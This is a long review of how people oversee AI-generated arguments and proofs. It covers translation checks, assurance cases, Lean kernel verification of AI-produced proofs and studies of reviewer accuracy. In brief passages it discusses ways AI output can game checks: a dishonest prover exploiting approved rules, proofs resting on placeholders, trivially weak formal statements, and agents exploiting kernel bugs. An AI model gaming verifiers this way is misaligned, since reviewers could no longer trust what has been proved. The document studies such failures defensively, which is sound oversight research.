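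More translations do not solve this problem. Let β be the share of questions on which the translations tend towards the same wrong answer. Li and colleagues prove that if k translations vote and the majority wins, the probability of a wrong answer lies between

β(1 − e^(−2k(½ − σ)²)) and β + e^(−2kδ²).

Each translation gives the wrong answer with probability at least 1 − σ on questions with a shared error, where σ is less than ½, and the right answer with probability at least ½ + δ on all other questions. As k grows, both limits approach β, so voting removes random errors but not shared misreadings. The proof assumes the translations are otherwise independent, which may be optimistic.

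*SymDiag* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also uses two translations, but to find out whether a failed step is badly reasoned or only badly translated. One translation follows the text closely, and the other first restates the step in stricter terms to expose hidden assumptions. If the translations give the step different meanings, or if a small rewording consistent with the text removes the failure, the system attributes the failure to translation. Otherwise it reports a reasoning error and gives evidence for it, such as a missing premise or a counterexample.

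A counterexample is a case in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. A reviewer can often check one without reading any formal logic. For line 4 of the valve argument, a counterexample might be a detection time of 2 seconds, a half-second delay in sending the command and a closing time of 1 second, which add up to 3.5 seconds rather than 3.

SymDiag can still miss errors. Both translations start from the same sentence, so if the same misreading of a word appears in both, it causes no disagreement. A step also needs to pass in only one approved translation, so a bad step may pass if that translation weakens the claim.

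### Sending people only what is left

If human attention is the scarcest resource, it makes sense to run automated checks first. Bąba and Chudziak propose starting with exact checks of structure, followed by a solver. A model then reviews what neither can settle, several models debate the uncertain cases, and people decide those that the debate leaves open. They have not yet built the solver stage. A weakness of this order is that people never see an error that a model confidently accepts, because they review only the cases that remain uncertain.

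He and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Natural Language*, have authors write down answers to the questions a critical reader would ask. Their language, Lara, is for research arguments. Strict steps, such as the step that establishes that 0.74 is greater than 0.71, go to a program that verifies them. Other steps follow a named pattern with mandatory questions. To conclude from an experiment that a new method is better, for instance, an author must cite evidence about randomisation, statistical power and whether the result holds under other conditions. The software then gives each claim one of four statuses:

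- *Justified*: at least one complete supporting argument survives all the objections in the record.
- *Defeated*: there are complete arguments, but objections overturn all of them.
- *Contested*: no supporting argument wins acceptance, but at least one remains undecided.
- *Gap*: the claim has no complete argument.

In their example, the claim that a method improves accuracy is a gap until someone answers the question about other conditions. The author then answers it, but also enters an objection, citing an experiment in which the improvement vanished, which defeats the claim. The comparison of 0.74 with 0.71 remains justified throughout. A reader who saw only that a machine had verified the numbers might have trusted the claim too.

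Lara's software does not establish that a measurement is accurate, or that a formal claim matches the English sentence next to it. The record for each match names an author and can show that someone has reviewed the match. This makes a person responsible for the match but does not help them judge it.

Eigner and colleagues' framework for auditing AI-produced research centres on whether what the software checks matches what the paper claims. They distinguish the claim, the artefact that the software runs (such as a formal theorem or a statistical script) and the verdict. A reliable tool gives the right verdict on the artefact, but no tool ensures that the artefact matches the claim. They therefore fix the list of claims before any tool runs, and require each tool to work from the original wording, not from another tool's code. An AI system then translates each artefact back into an ordinary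 sentence for comparison with the claim.

The auditor also changes one assumption or figure at a time and reruns the check. In the valve argument, an auditor could raise the closing time from 1 second to 20. If the software still accepted that the valve closes within 10 seconds, it would not be using the figure.

In this framework, people state the claims and the conditions for accepting them, review the readings the software chose, settle each mismatch the audit found, and confirm doubtful entries in the record of who contributed what. If a sentence could be true on one reading and false on another, the software tests both. In a small demonstration, it proved one reading of an ambiguous claim and refuted the other.

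Eigner and colleagues acknowledge that two systems with the same misreading will agree, so they never count agreement between tools as evidence that the translation is right. A person reviews the chosen readings even when every tool agrees, which gives some protection. But that person can review only the readings that the software recorded as choices, so the review misses any ambiguity that neither the software nor the author detected.

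### Approving a rule once

Instead of judging every step, reviewers could also approve a rule of inference once, and software would apply it wherever its conditions were met. If an argument used the same few rules hundreds of times, reviewers could spend hours on each rule. Similarly, a reviewer who is satisfied that a computer program always returns a number larger than its input would not need to check this for each output.

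Solvers already work this way for the rules of deductive logic. Even these rules can produce a false conclusion when a word changes its meaning. Graydon's *Formal Assurance Arguments* gives the example of a financial institution called the Desert Bank. Banks are next to rivers and the Desert Bank is a bank, so it must be next to a river. Each premise is true in one sense of "bank", and any reviewer would approve the rule, but software that treats "bank" as one symbol will draw the false conclusion.

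Rules about the physical world can fail even if every word keeps its meaning. Line 3 of the valve argument relies on the rule that a controller reading a sensor every n seconds detects a change within n seconds. This rule fails if the pressure passes its limit and drops again between two readings, or if one reading fails, though most people would probably accept it. Someone looking at the tank and controller is more likely to think of such exceptions than someone who sees only the general rule.

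Some rules do no harm when applied once but lead to false conclusions when applied many times. Suppose reviewers agree that two parts are interchangeable if their lengths differ by no more than 0.1 mm, and that if A is interchangeable with B and B with C, then A is interchangeable with C. In a row of 50 parts, each 0.1 mm longer than the last, software can use these rules to derive that the first and fiftieth parts are interchangeable, although their lengths differ by 4.9 mm.

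Reviewers can attach conditions to a rule, much as Lara attaches questions to its patterns, but somebody then has to judge in each case whether the conditions hold, which uses up some of the time saved. Wrongly approving a rule also does more harm than wrongly accepting a single step, because it lets through an error in every case where the rule fails, and a dishonest prover can search for such cases. One possible safeguard is to test whether a prover can use the approved rules to argue for both a claim and its opposite.

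### The experience of assurance cases

Safety engineers were debating what to leave to software long before language models could write arguments. Rushby holds that all doubt belongs in the premises, so *On the Interpretation Of Assurance Case Arguments* (2015) separates evidential steps from reasoning steps. Evidential steps rest on observations such as test results, and people weigh this evidence and accept a claim when its support passes a threshold. Reasoning steps combine claims and must be deductive.

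To weigh evidence E for a claim C, Rushby suggests asking how probable E would be if C were true and how probable it would be if C were false. One measure that compares the two is

(P(E | C) − P(E | not C)) / (P(E | C) + P(E | not C)).

In his illustration, which uses invented probabilities, a correct system passes its tests 98.53% of the time and an incorrect one 33.07% of the time. The measure is about 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the tests are rather weak evidence. Yet a system that passes has a 99.49% probability of being correct, mainly because that probability was already about 98.5% before the tests. A reviewer who asks only whether the claim is probably true could easily overestimate how much the tests support it.

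Rushby's practical reason for requiring deductive steps is that a reviewer can judge a step without looking at the rest of the argument if the lower claims imply the higher one. If they merely suggest it, there is a gap. Unless the gap is too small to matter, another part of the argument has to fill it, and the reviewer needs to see that part as well. This makes step-level review of ordinary prose seriously difficult, because many steps in prose only make their conclusions likely.

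An author can often make a step deductive by strengthening a premise. Graydon gives the example of an argument that engineers searched adequately for hazards and have dealt with all those they found. This does not prove that they have dealt with every hazard. Changing the first premise to "the engineers have found every hazard" makes that conclusion follow, but moves the doubt into the premise. Rushby would see this as progress, because reviewers would know where to look for the doubt. Later, in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) treat logic as only part of the assessment, alongside probability, the outcome of a deliberate search for objections, and the risks that remain.

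Rushby notes that deductive steps also need a second check to confirm that each claim means the same thing where the argument establishes it and where it uses it. This check would expose the error in the Desert Bank example. Although it covers one claim at a time, the reviewer has to see at least two steps.

Established review procedures require even more context. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), which covers a widely used way of drawing assurance cases, includes Kelly's four-stage review procedure. Reviewers must first understand the argument, presumably because it is hard to criticise otherwise. Someone who reviews single steps has to start criticising without that understanding. Software can check the argument's form and perhaps do some of the checks that it is complete enough to assess. Yu and colleagues had four language models,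 now dated, review assurance cases. The models found some real weaknesses, but they sometimes invented details or gave advice too general to be useful, so people still had to refine the reviews.

Graydon doubts that formalising these arguments is worth the work. He examined 20 papers that proposed some form of it. Six claimed or implied that mechanical checks justify more confidence in an argument's conclusion, but none offered substantial evidence. One paper cited the fallacies that Greenwell and colleagues had found in real safety cases, but formal verification alone cannot detect fallacies of that kind. Many of the managers and engineers who need to understand a safety case also cannot read formal notation. Language models have since made formalisation easier, and systems like VeriCoT can present the premises in plain English. These advances somewhat weaken the objections about effort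 and readership, but not the one about fallacies.

Graydon also argues against letting software check the formal part of an argument while people review only the rest. For example, a safety argument might include a measurement of how long a program takes to run, made on the false assumption that nothing ever interrupts it. Whether the error matters depends on how the argument uses the measurement, so a reviewer who sees this premise without the steps that rely on it cannot tell.

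## What people must still judge when a proof assistant checks every inference

Software can check every inference in a mathematical argument of any length if the argument is written as a formal proof, which spells out each step down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. People used to write such proofs by hand. The one for the Kepler conjecture, about packing spheres, took about 20 work-years (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for which its AI had produced 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. Human reviewers have no steps to judge in such proofs, which makes it easier to see what else they must judge.

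### How the kernel works

Lean checks proofs with its kernel, a small program that accepts or rejects each inference. In Lean, every mathematical statement is a type, which works like a specification, and a proof of the statement is an object that fits it. A proof that uses an earlier theorem must supply a fitting object for each of that theorem's conditions. The olympiad solution that confused "S cannot contain both d and −d" with "all nonzero elements of S have the same sign" would fail this requirement, because a proof of the first statement does not fit the second.

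Authors seldom write out a full proof. They write short commands that other programs expand into one, and the kernel checks the result, so nobody has to trust the author or those programs. In *Validating a Lean Proof*, part of the reference manual, Lean's developers put unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as code written to mislead the user and recommend stricter checks for both.

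A proof can also cite anything in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, which contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. Human experts review what goes into it.

### Four questions about a checked proof

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard explains how to interpret the claim that a theorem is correct because Lean checked it in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena. He poses four questions, and eight days later an important case came up. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. He had found it with Anthropic's model Claude, and it consisted of 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), using Buzzard's questions:

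| Question | Answer for the Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|
| 1. Does the formal statement match the informal one? | Mathlib already contained the statement, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it |
| 2. Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same raw proof file |
| 3. Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent tools found the proved theorem identical to Mathlib's statement |
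| 4. Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel? | Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the raw proof |

Answering the second question can require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he declined to say anything about the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

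The third question arises because code can compile without proving what it appears to prove. Lean lets authors mark an unfinished proof with a placeholder that makes it assume the result. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) mentions an audit that rejected 19 of 44 compiled proofs from a test of one model because they relied on this placeholder. An author can also add an axiom, or define a familiar word in an unfamiliar way deep inside a large code base. For the Riemann hypothesis, the communities therefore wrote the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and compared the proved theorem with that statement.

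People have to set up these checks, but software determines the results, and anyone with a large enough computer can repeat them. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein documents his own checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. All 175,187 files compiled, two kernels accepted the proof, and its theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms.

### A false proof that two checkers accepted

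The fourth question came up recently, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture on 25 July 2026 and Lean's kernel accepted it. The conjecture is that you will always reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. De Moura (2026), Lean's creator, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel skipped a check on certain arguments in one complicated kind of definition. An argument of the wrong type could therefore be used to prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Lean's developers produced a fix within an hour of receiving the bug report on 28 July.

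The false proof in July had also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a separately written kernel that had a different bug. Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, concludes in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that second checkers may not be worthwhile. He knew of no case where one had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Two days after Paulson's article, de Moura reported that a search with a cybersecurity AI had found several more bugs in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. A second checker therefore helps, but it can also miss errors.

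Since then, Lean's developers have added a kernel that comes with a proof of its reliability. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes this kernel, con-leche, which cannot accept a contradiction as long as standard set theory is consistent and the compiler works correctly. Claude wrote both con-leche and its reliability proof under the close supervision of the Lean developer Joachim Breitner. Claude had thus helped produce both the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and one of the programs that checked it. This would be worrying if con-leche were the only checker, but kernels that other people wrote also accepted the proof. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner adds that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to.

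### What the theorem says

That leaves the first question, which no kernel can answer. Buzzard illustrates it with this attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, here in ordinary notation:

For all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

Lean's natural numbers include 0. If a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ and cⁿ are both 0, so the statement is false. It still compiles, because Lean requires only that a statement be meaningful. A proof of it will not compile, so someone would find the mistake as soon as they tried to prove the theorem.

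A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous than one that makes it too strong, because it makes a proof easier to find, while the other tends to prevent one. Suppose someone excludes 0 but also adds the condition that a is greater than c. Then aⁿ is greater than cⁿ, so the statement is true for a reason unrelated to Fermat, and any kernel will accept a proof of a line or two. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a formalisation of kinetic theory in which Lean had accepted a statement about a class of functions whose only member was the zero function. A human reviewer noticed that this made the statement trivially true.

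The formal statement can also be a valid theorem but a different one from the paper's. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Friedman, 2026) reports that its models needed an average of three hours per result. By Buzzard's count, 290 of the results came with Lean code, and for about 38 of these the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents what OpenAI says is a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but someone who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume that Lean had checked the conjecture. Three papers without Lean code have since been retracted over a sign error, a kind of error that a kernel catches in any proof it checks.

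### When the definitions are the hard part

A formal statement may be a single line that uses terms with thousands of lines of definitions behind them. How much people have to read depends mainly on whether Mathlib already has those definitions:

| Statement | What people must read to know what it says |
|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | A statement that was already in Mathlib |
| Ten results that OpenAI released in August 2026 | 12 files with 218 new definitions |
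| Classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 lines of definitions |
| Hodge conjecture (statement only) | More than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib |

The classification of finite simple groups lists the building blocks of all finite groups. Most belong to infinite families, but 26 exceptions, the sporadic groups, each need their own definition. In the formal proof that the company Axiom announced, these definitions come from an AI-generated library. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked them carefully, and he considers the existence of the proof by far the best evidence that the statement is right. The proof is good evidence against some errors, such as a definition that describes the wrong group, because the right group would then be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. But a definition loose enough to fit many groups would only make the theorem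 easier to prove, so the proof's existence does not rule out that kind of error.

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, found that the proofs of the ten August results take up 379 times as much space as the statements. Because the kernel checks the proofs, people can skip nearly all the reading, but the statements and definitions they must still read are hard to judge. One file has 40 definitions of its own, including versions of Turing machines and the complexity class NP, and a theorem about NP is only as meaningful as its definition of NP. According to the project's records, only AI agents had reviewed the file. Few people know both the mathematics and Lean well enough to review such definitions, and Kallel and El Louadi expect the shortage to get worse as proofs become easier to produce.

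Even when people formalize a theorem carefully, the formal statement can differ subtly from the intended one. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture bounds the density of a packing inside a ball of radius r by π/√18 + c/r. Kallel and El Louadi cite an observation that c may differ from one packing to another, whereas the intended statement has a single c for all packings. For any one packing, c/r still goes to zero as r grows, so the formal version still limits density to π/√18, but it does not give a common rate at which the bound approaches that value for all packings.

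Another of the August results is a counterexample to a conjecture by Connes about groups and the algebras that arise from them. A critic objected that the groups in it lack a property that the conjecture requires. Kallel and El Louadi treat this as a dispute that nobody can settle by reading the statement, because it concerns whether certain lemmas apply to the groups. But the kernel has checked that inference. By their own account, the formal statement includes the property and defines it in the standard way, so the critic is mistaken unless the kernel was wrong or another definition is at fault. Some participants in the debate asked language models which side was right, which suggests that they did not know which questions the Lean proof had already settled.

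### Software that looks for mismatches

Kallel and El Louadi argue that software can't take over this last task even in principle. Comparing a formal statement with an informal question mechanically requires a formal version of the question, and someone has to judge whether that version is right. The argument, which they take from the philosopher James Fetzer, shows that human judgment has to come in somewhere, but not that people must judge every theorem from scratch. Once experts have approved Mathlib's definition of the Riemann zeta function, for example, others can use it without judging it again. Software can also find many mismatches, even though it can't certify that there are none.

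*Beyond LLM Judge* combines three checks of this kind. In the first, one model compares the Lean statement directly with the original, and another translates the Lean back into English, without seeing the programmer's comments, for a separate comparison. The second check evaluates both sides of an equation at sample points. The third looks for empty statements by replacing the conclusion with a meaningless one and trying the same proof again. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the assumptions contradict each other. The team added this check after a model approved a statement, about the zeros of certain functions, that turned out to have contradictory assumptions.

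They compared the combination with a single judgment by GPT-5.5 on statements that already had labels:

| Test set | Wrong statements accepted: three checks | Wrong statements accepted: GPT-5.5 | Correct statements flagged: three checks | Correct statements flagged: GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special functions | 5 of 289 | 28 of 289 | 45.1% | 17.6% |
| Graduate-level problems | 3 of 106 | 10 of 106 | 38.4% | 11.4% |
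| Undergraduate problems | 14 of 204 | 26 of 204 | 14.7% | 8.0% |

The three checks let through far fewer wrong statements but raised many more false alarms. On the first set they accepted 105 of 471 statements, so people would have had to review the other 366, of which 82 were correct. Many of the wrong statements were deliberate alterations, and an ordinary library would presumably contain fewer errors. If an equation fails only at a few isolated points, as in Fermat-like errors, the sample used in the numerical check will probably miss them.

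*Paper2Lean* (2026) describes a system that formalises whole research papers. Four experts compared its output for 20 papers with the originals, with two experts on each paper, and judged 473 of 494 items faithful. They judged the other 21 unfaithful, although all of them had complete proofs that Lean accepted. That is an error rate of only 4.3%, but it means about one mismatch per paper.

When the code proves a different result in the paper, as with Lech's conjecture, it would help to know which formal statement corresponds to which theorem. LeanTrail, the system described in *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026), retrieves a short list of possible Lean counterparts for each definition and theorem in a paper. It then follows a fixed procedure to trace whether the proofs are complete, and uses a model only to assess whether the meanings match. A person can start from that list instead of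 searching the code.

The new division of labour is already routine in some projects. In the control engineering study *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), the researchers had an AI assistant help write the Lean code and reviewed only the statements and how well they matched the original results.

### A checked theorem with an unchecked explanation

Suppose an AI system gives its user a written proof and a Lean proof of the same theorem, and a person has confirmed that the Lean statement is right. The user can then believe the theorem, but has learned nothing about whether the written proof is correct. In *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers*, Le Duc and Liberti (2025) show that a procedure in which people compare only the premises and the conclusion guarantees the formal proof, and they point out that it does not guarantee the written one. A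 model that gets stuck while translating a flawed argument can prove the same theorem another way.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, does not correspond to the written proof. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer can solve. Their hardness proof concerns a method that would work for every possible text, so it leaves open how well people or models can do on a particular paper. The mismatch does not cast doubt on the theorem in Lean, but it matters to those who want to learn from the written argument or reuse part of it.

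A formal proof can follow the reasoning of the written one, but someone has to make it do so. Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tried this with the first three books of Euclid's *Elements* in *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?*. One of Euclid's theorems is that a triangle with two equal angles also has two equal sides. Euclid proves it by supposing that one side is longer, cutting off the extra length, and showing that a smaller triangle would then equal a larger one, which is absurd. A Lean proof can instead flip the triangle over and lay it on itself. This proof is valid but uses none of Euclid's reasoning, and Lean treats the two as interchangeable.

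The Pistis system divides Euclid's text into pieces that each make one assertion and gives each assertion its own formal step, in the original order. Software checks the order and checks that every proposition Euclid cites is available before he uses it. Human experts check that each piece makes only one assertion and that its formula means the same thing. People are again reviewing single steps, but they now judge whether the formula matches the sentence, while the proof assistant's kernel checks whether the step follows.

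In 127 blinded reviews, people preferred the Pistis proofs 2.89 times as often as those of LeanEuclid, an earlier formalisation that also aimed to follow Euclid. This shows that Pistis improved on LeanEuclid, but it doesn't measure how closely either one follows the original. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect match is impossible, because Euclid leaves gaps that a formal proof has to fill. They found at least 52 gaps, including two wrong citations in the translated text. If a step cannot be proved, Pistis looks for a counterexample or tries to prove the opposite, which makes a repair less likely to hide an error.

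### Proofs that nobody understands

Alpöge published no readable version of his proof. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Some mathematicians and philosophers think a proof nobody has understood lacks something essential.

In 1979, decades before Lean, the computer scientists De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process in which people read it, doubt it, simplify it, teach it and use it over many years. They objected that machine verifications are too long and unreadable to go through this process. Kallel and El Louadi retell the argument and think it still holds despite the success of proof assistants, because trust still comes from readers. However, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis did go through a kind of social process. Within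 a day, dozens of people had compiled it, compared its statement with Mathlib's and run it through rival checkers. They were examining the statement and the software, and hardly anyone was reading the argument.

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, hold that proofs must be intelligible and shareable to justify mathematical beliefs. In their view, a proof is special because a reader can in principle check it without trusting anybody. Friedman, a mathematician, believes results that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority", and says he does not know that they are true until he has studied them himself. This standard seems too strict as an account of how mathematicians know things. De Toffoli and Duede themselves acknowledge that mathematicians have to trust one another about tools outside their own expertise, and a kernel with a proof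 of its own reliability may well deserve as much trust as a busy colleague.

Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, conclude that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to be useful to mathematicians. Some failed proofs have been exceptionally valuable, and a correct proof that teaches nobody anything contributes little. They cite Yehuda Rav's thought experiment about an oracle that can tell whether any mathematical proposition is true. Rav thought such an oracle would end mathematics, because mathematicians develop new concepts and methods while searching for proofs.

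The usual reply is that correctness and understanding are separate goods, and a proof can provide one before the other. Weatherall and Wolfson's own argument partly supports this. If a proof can be correct without being understood, then a lack of understanding is no reason to doubt the theorem. *Mathematical Proof Between Generations* (2022) recommended that results ideally have both a formal proof and one written for people. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) reports that the Leiden Declaration, a 2026 statement on AI and mathematics, also names "certainty and understanding" as purposes of proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities took the same position when they declared full confidence in Alpöge's proof and looked forward to work that would explain its ideas.

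This reply seems right for someone who only has to decide whether to accept a claim. But understanding also helps people notice that a formal statement is wrong. Anyone who asked *why* the theorem about kinetic theory was true would soon have discovered that it concerned only the zero function. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Erdős about distances between points in the plane. Five mathematicians published a short version of the proof the same day, having verified it themselves, and other mathematicians accepted the result within weeks.

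The Riemann hypothesis will take longer. Two days after the release, Rubinstein had a 265-page draft of a guide to the proof, written with help from three AI systems. The draft reduces the hypothesis to thirteen other statements in the language of classical number theory but does not fully prove any of them, so anyone who wants to know why they are true still has to read the Lean code.

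## How accurately people judge single steps

Most AI-generated arguments do not come with a Lean proof, so people still have to judge the steps. They can accept a flawed step (a false pass) or reject a sound one (a false alarm). Few studies have measured how often reviewers make these errors when they see only part of an argument. The most direct test is Ought's 2020 experiment with film reviews, in which people wrote the arguments as well as judging them.

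### A direct test with film reviews

In each trial, an expert read a review by the critic Roger Ebert and made a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations". The expert had to be at least 90% confident that the claim was true, or equally confident that it was false. The expert then built a claim tree to support the claim, even if it was false. The tree had the claim, called the root claim, at the top and subclaims below it, each with short quotations from the review as evidence. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotations that seemed to undermine the steps.

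The judges had not read the review. They saw one step and the opposing quotations, but not the rest of the tree. Some judges estimated how likely the root claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others estimated how likely a subclaim was, given the quotations. All answered with a probability from 0% to 100%.

Ought analysed 49 trees, 25 of which had false root claims. The trees had 207 steps, about four each, and the judges made 1,552 judgments, about 7.5 per step. To decide whether a step passed, the researchers compared a chosen percentile of the judges' estimates with a threshold. A tree passed only if all its steps did. There are other possible rules for combining judgments.

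Without seeing an argument, judges guessed correctly for only 20 of 51 claims. With the trees, 11 claims passed under the best settings, and 10 of them were true, for a precision of 0.91. The other 14 of the 24 true claims failed, so recall was 0.42. One more false pass would have lowered the precision to 0.83.

The researchers chose these settings after seeing the data, and other settings gave much worse results:

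| Percentile of the estimates | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Share of all verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

Rejecting every claim would have given the right verdict for 51% of the trees, so the last row is barely better. The settings in the first two rows use the lowest estimate for each step, so a single very sceptical judge could usually cause a tree to be rejected.

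The settings mattered so much because judges disagreed widely about the same step. They also tended to accept what they read. For most steps the average estimate was above 50%, even where the expert who wrote the claim thought it false. Some true claims seemed obviously true to everyone, but judges never all found the same false claim obviously false. Averaging the estimates would therefore have let more false claims through, because the other judges would have outweighed the few who noticed a problem.

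It is also unclear whether dividing the arguments into subclaims helped. When judges saw the root claim with quotations directly below it and no subclaims, the best precision was 0.82 and the recall was 0.36. With so few trees, the difference could easily be due to chance. Some judges of the larger trees also had up to 50% more text to read, which may have helped them.

Ought's own employees wrote the claims and trees, and they picked claims that suited small trees. Some judges saw several steps of the same tree, although the researchers asked about this and excluded judgments that the other steps might have influenced. The experiment shows that people who see one step at a time can tell some good arguments from bad ones, but 0.91 is not a reliable estimate of how well they do it.

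### Noticing what is missing

To study the mistakes, the researchers used the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. They list 9 false claims that passed and 12 true claims that failed. In 8 of the 9 false passes, judges overlooked that part of the claim had no evidence. With 12 true claims accepted, 9 false passes would give a precision of 0.57 rather than the published 0.60, so one of the published figures is slightly off.

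One of these claims was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world even though China had banned the film. It had four subclaims:

1. The reviewer emphasises the film's political statements about Chinese history.
2. The reviewer emphasises its criticism of Chinese Communism.
3. The reviewer describes its politically charged reception.
4. The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

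None of the four subclaims states that the politics caused the excitement, but readers can easily infer it because the first three are about politics and the fourth is about excitement. The reviewer was actually excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. A judge could reject this step without reading the review, because the root claim does not follow even if all four subclaims are true.

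The second expert couldn't point out the gap, because rebuttals had to be quotations and no sentence in the review mentions that the evidence is missing. Ought suggested letting experts write rebuttals in their own words, but did not test this.

Most of the false alarms had other causes. Mistakes by the experts who built the trees, such as making a subclaim too specific, contributed to 8 of the 12. In 6 cases the evidence was ambiguous or too indirect for a small tree. For example, a film critic may spend two paragraphs describing scenes that make a film avant-garde without using the word, and no short quotation conveys the scenes' combined effect.

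In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested on a larger scale whether people notice missing reasoning. They recruited 800 people online and showed each a picture with a short description of a situation, a moral judgment about it, and a model's written reasoning for that judgment. Some of the reasoning had no errors. In the rest, the researchers had planted an omission (a missing premise or inference), a contradiction or an invented detail. They asked each participant whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, and then asked six models a similar question.

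| Reasoning | People who reported an error | Detection rates of the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Free of errors | 15.5% (false alarms) | |
| Omission | 39.4% | 30–68% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 70–94% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 50–88% |

When there was no error, 15.5% of people still reported one. An omission raised that share by only about 24 percentage points, while a contradiction or an invented detail raised it by more than 50. Readers can find a contradiction or an invented detail in the text, but they have to notice an omission from what is missing. Park and colleagues add that people may assume a missing premise is too obvious to state and supply it themselves without asking whether it is true. People may sometimes be right to do this, in which case the low detection rate partly reflects omissions that weren't serious errors.

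The models' results also varied when the researchers repeated the question. In five attempts at each of 50 examples per error type, a model found every contradiction every time, but it found omissions in only 28.4% of attempts and missed 58% of them in all five. Detection of omissions also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. With a general question about errors, it was 31%. Describing the types of error to look for raised it to 79%, while the false alarm rate stayed at 20%. A prompt aimed specifically at omissions raised it to 90%, but also led to objections to half of the error-free examples.

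A list of error types might also help human reviewers and would take almost no effort to provide, but Park and colleagues did not test this. Unlike step-level reviewers, their participants read the entire reasoning and answered only yes or no, so some who correctly reported an error may have had a different one in mind.

### Trust in the source

The same experiment varied the tone of the reasoning, with some participants reading words such as "definitely" and "obvious", others reading "might" and "perhaps", and a third group reading a neutral version. People reported errors in 40.5% of the confident versions and 50.4% of the hedged ones. These averages appear to include the error-free reasoning, so part of the difference may come from fewer false alarms, but tone had its strongest effect on omissions. Willingness to trust the system hardly changed, at 2.70 and 2.56 on a seven-point scale.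 Asking reviewers how much they trust the system would therefore not reveal that a confident tone made them less critical.

It would be easy to remove words like "obviously" from a step before a person reviews it. Removing hedges would take more care, because "the valve may close within 3 seconds" is a different claim from "the valve closes within 3 seconds".

People who missed a planted error gave the system an average trust rating of 3.12, close to the 3.23 from people who had read error-free reasoning. Those who reported the error gave it an average of 1.99. This means that people rely on an argument with a flaw they miss about as much as on a good one.

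Reviewers also bring expectations about whoever produced the argument. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people who knew that a model was usually, but not always, right. The participants judged whole answers rather than steps. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban (an invented language), and few participants had any expertise in these fields. Every question had two possible answers.

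| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 192 people recruited online | 106 freelancers who had done well in a short trial |
| Questions per person | 4 | 48 |
| What everyone could do | Question the model, for about 7 minutes per question | Read the model's answer, then search the web for about 20 minutes |
| Extra help for half of them | The model's arguments for both answers | The model's suggestions for what to look up |
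| Right answers without extra help | 69% | 74% |
| Right answers with extra help | 73% | 73% |
| Right answers from the model alone | 75% | 75% |

The extra help did not significantly increase the overall share of right answers in either study. In the first study, people got 55% right on their own and 71% after talking to the model, which was significantly below the 75% they would have got by always accepting its original answer.

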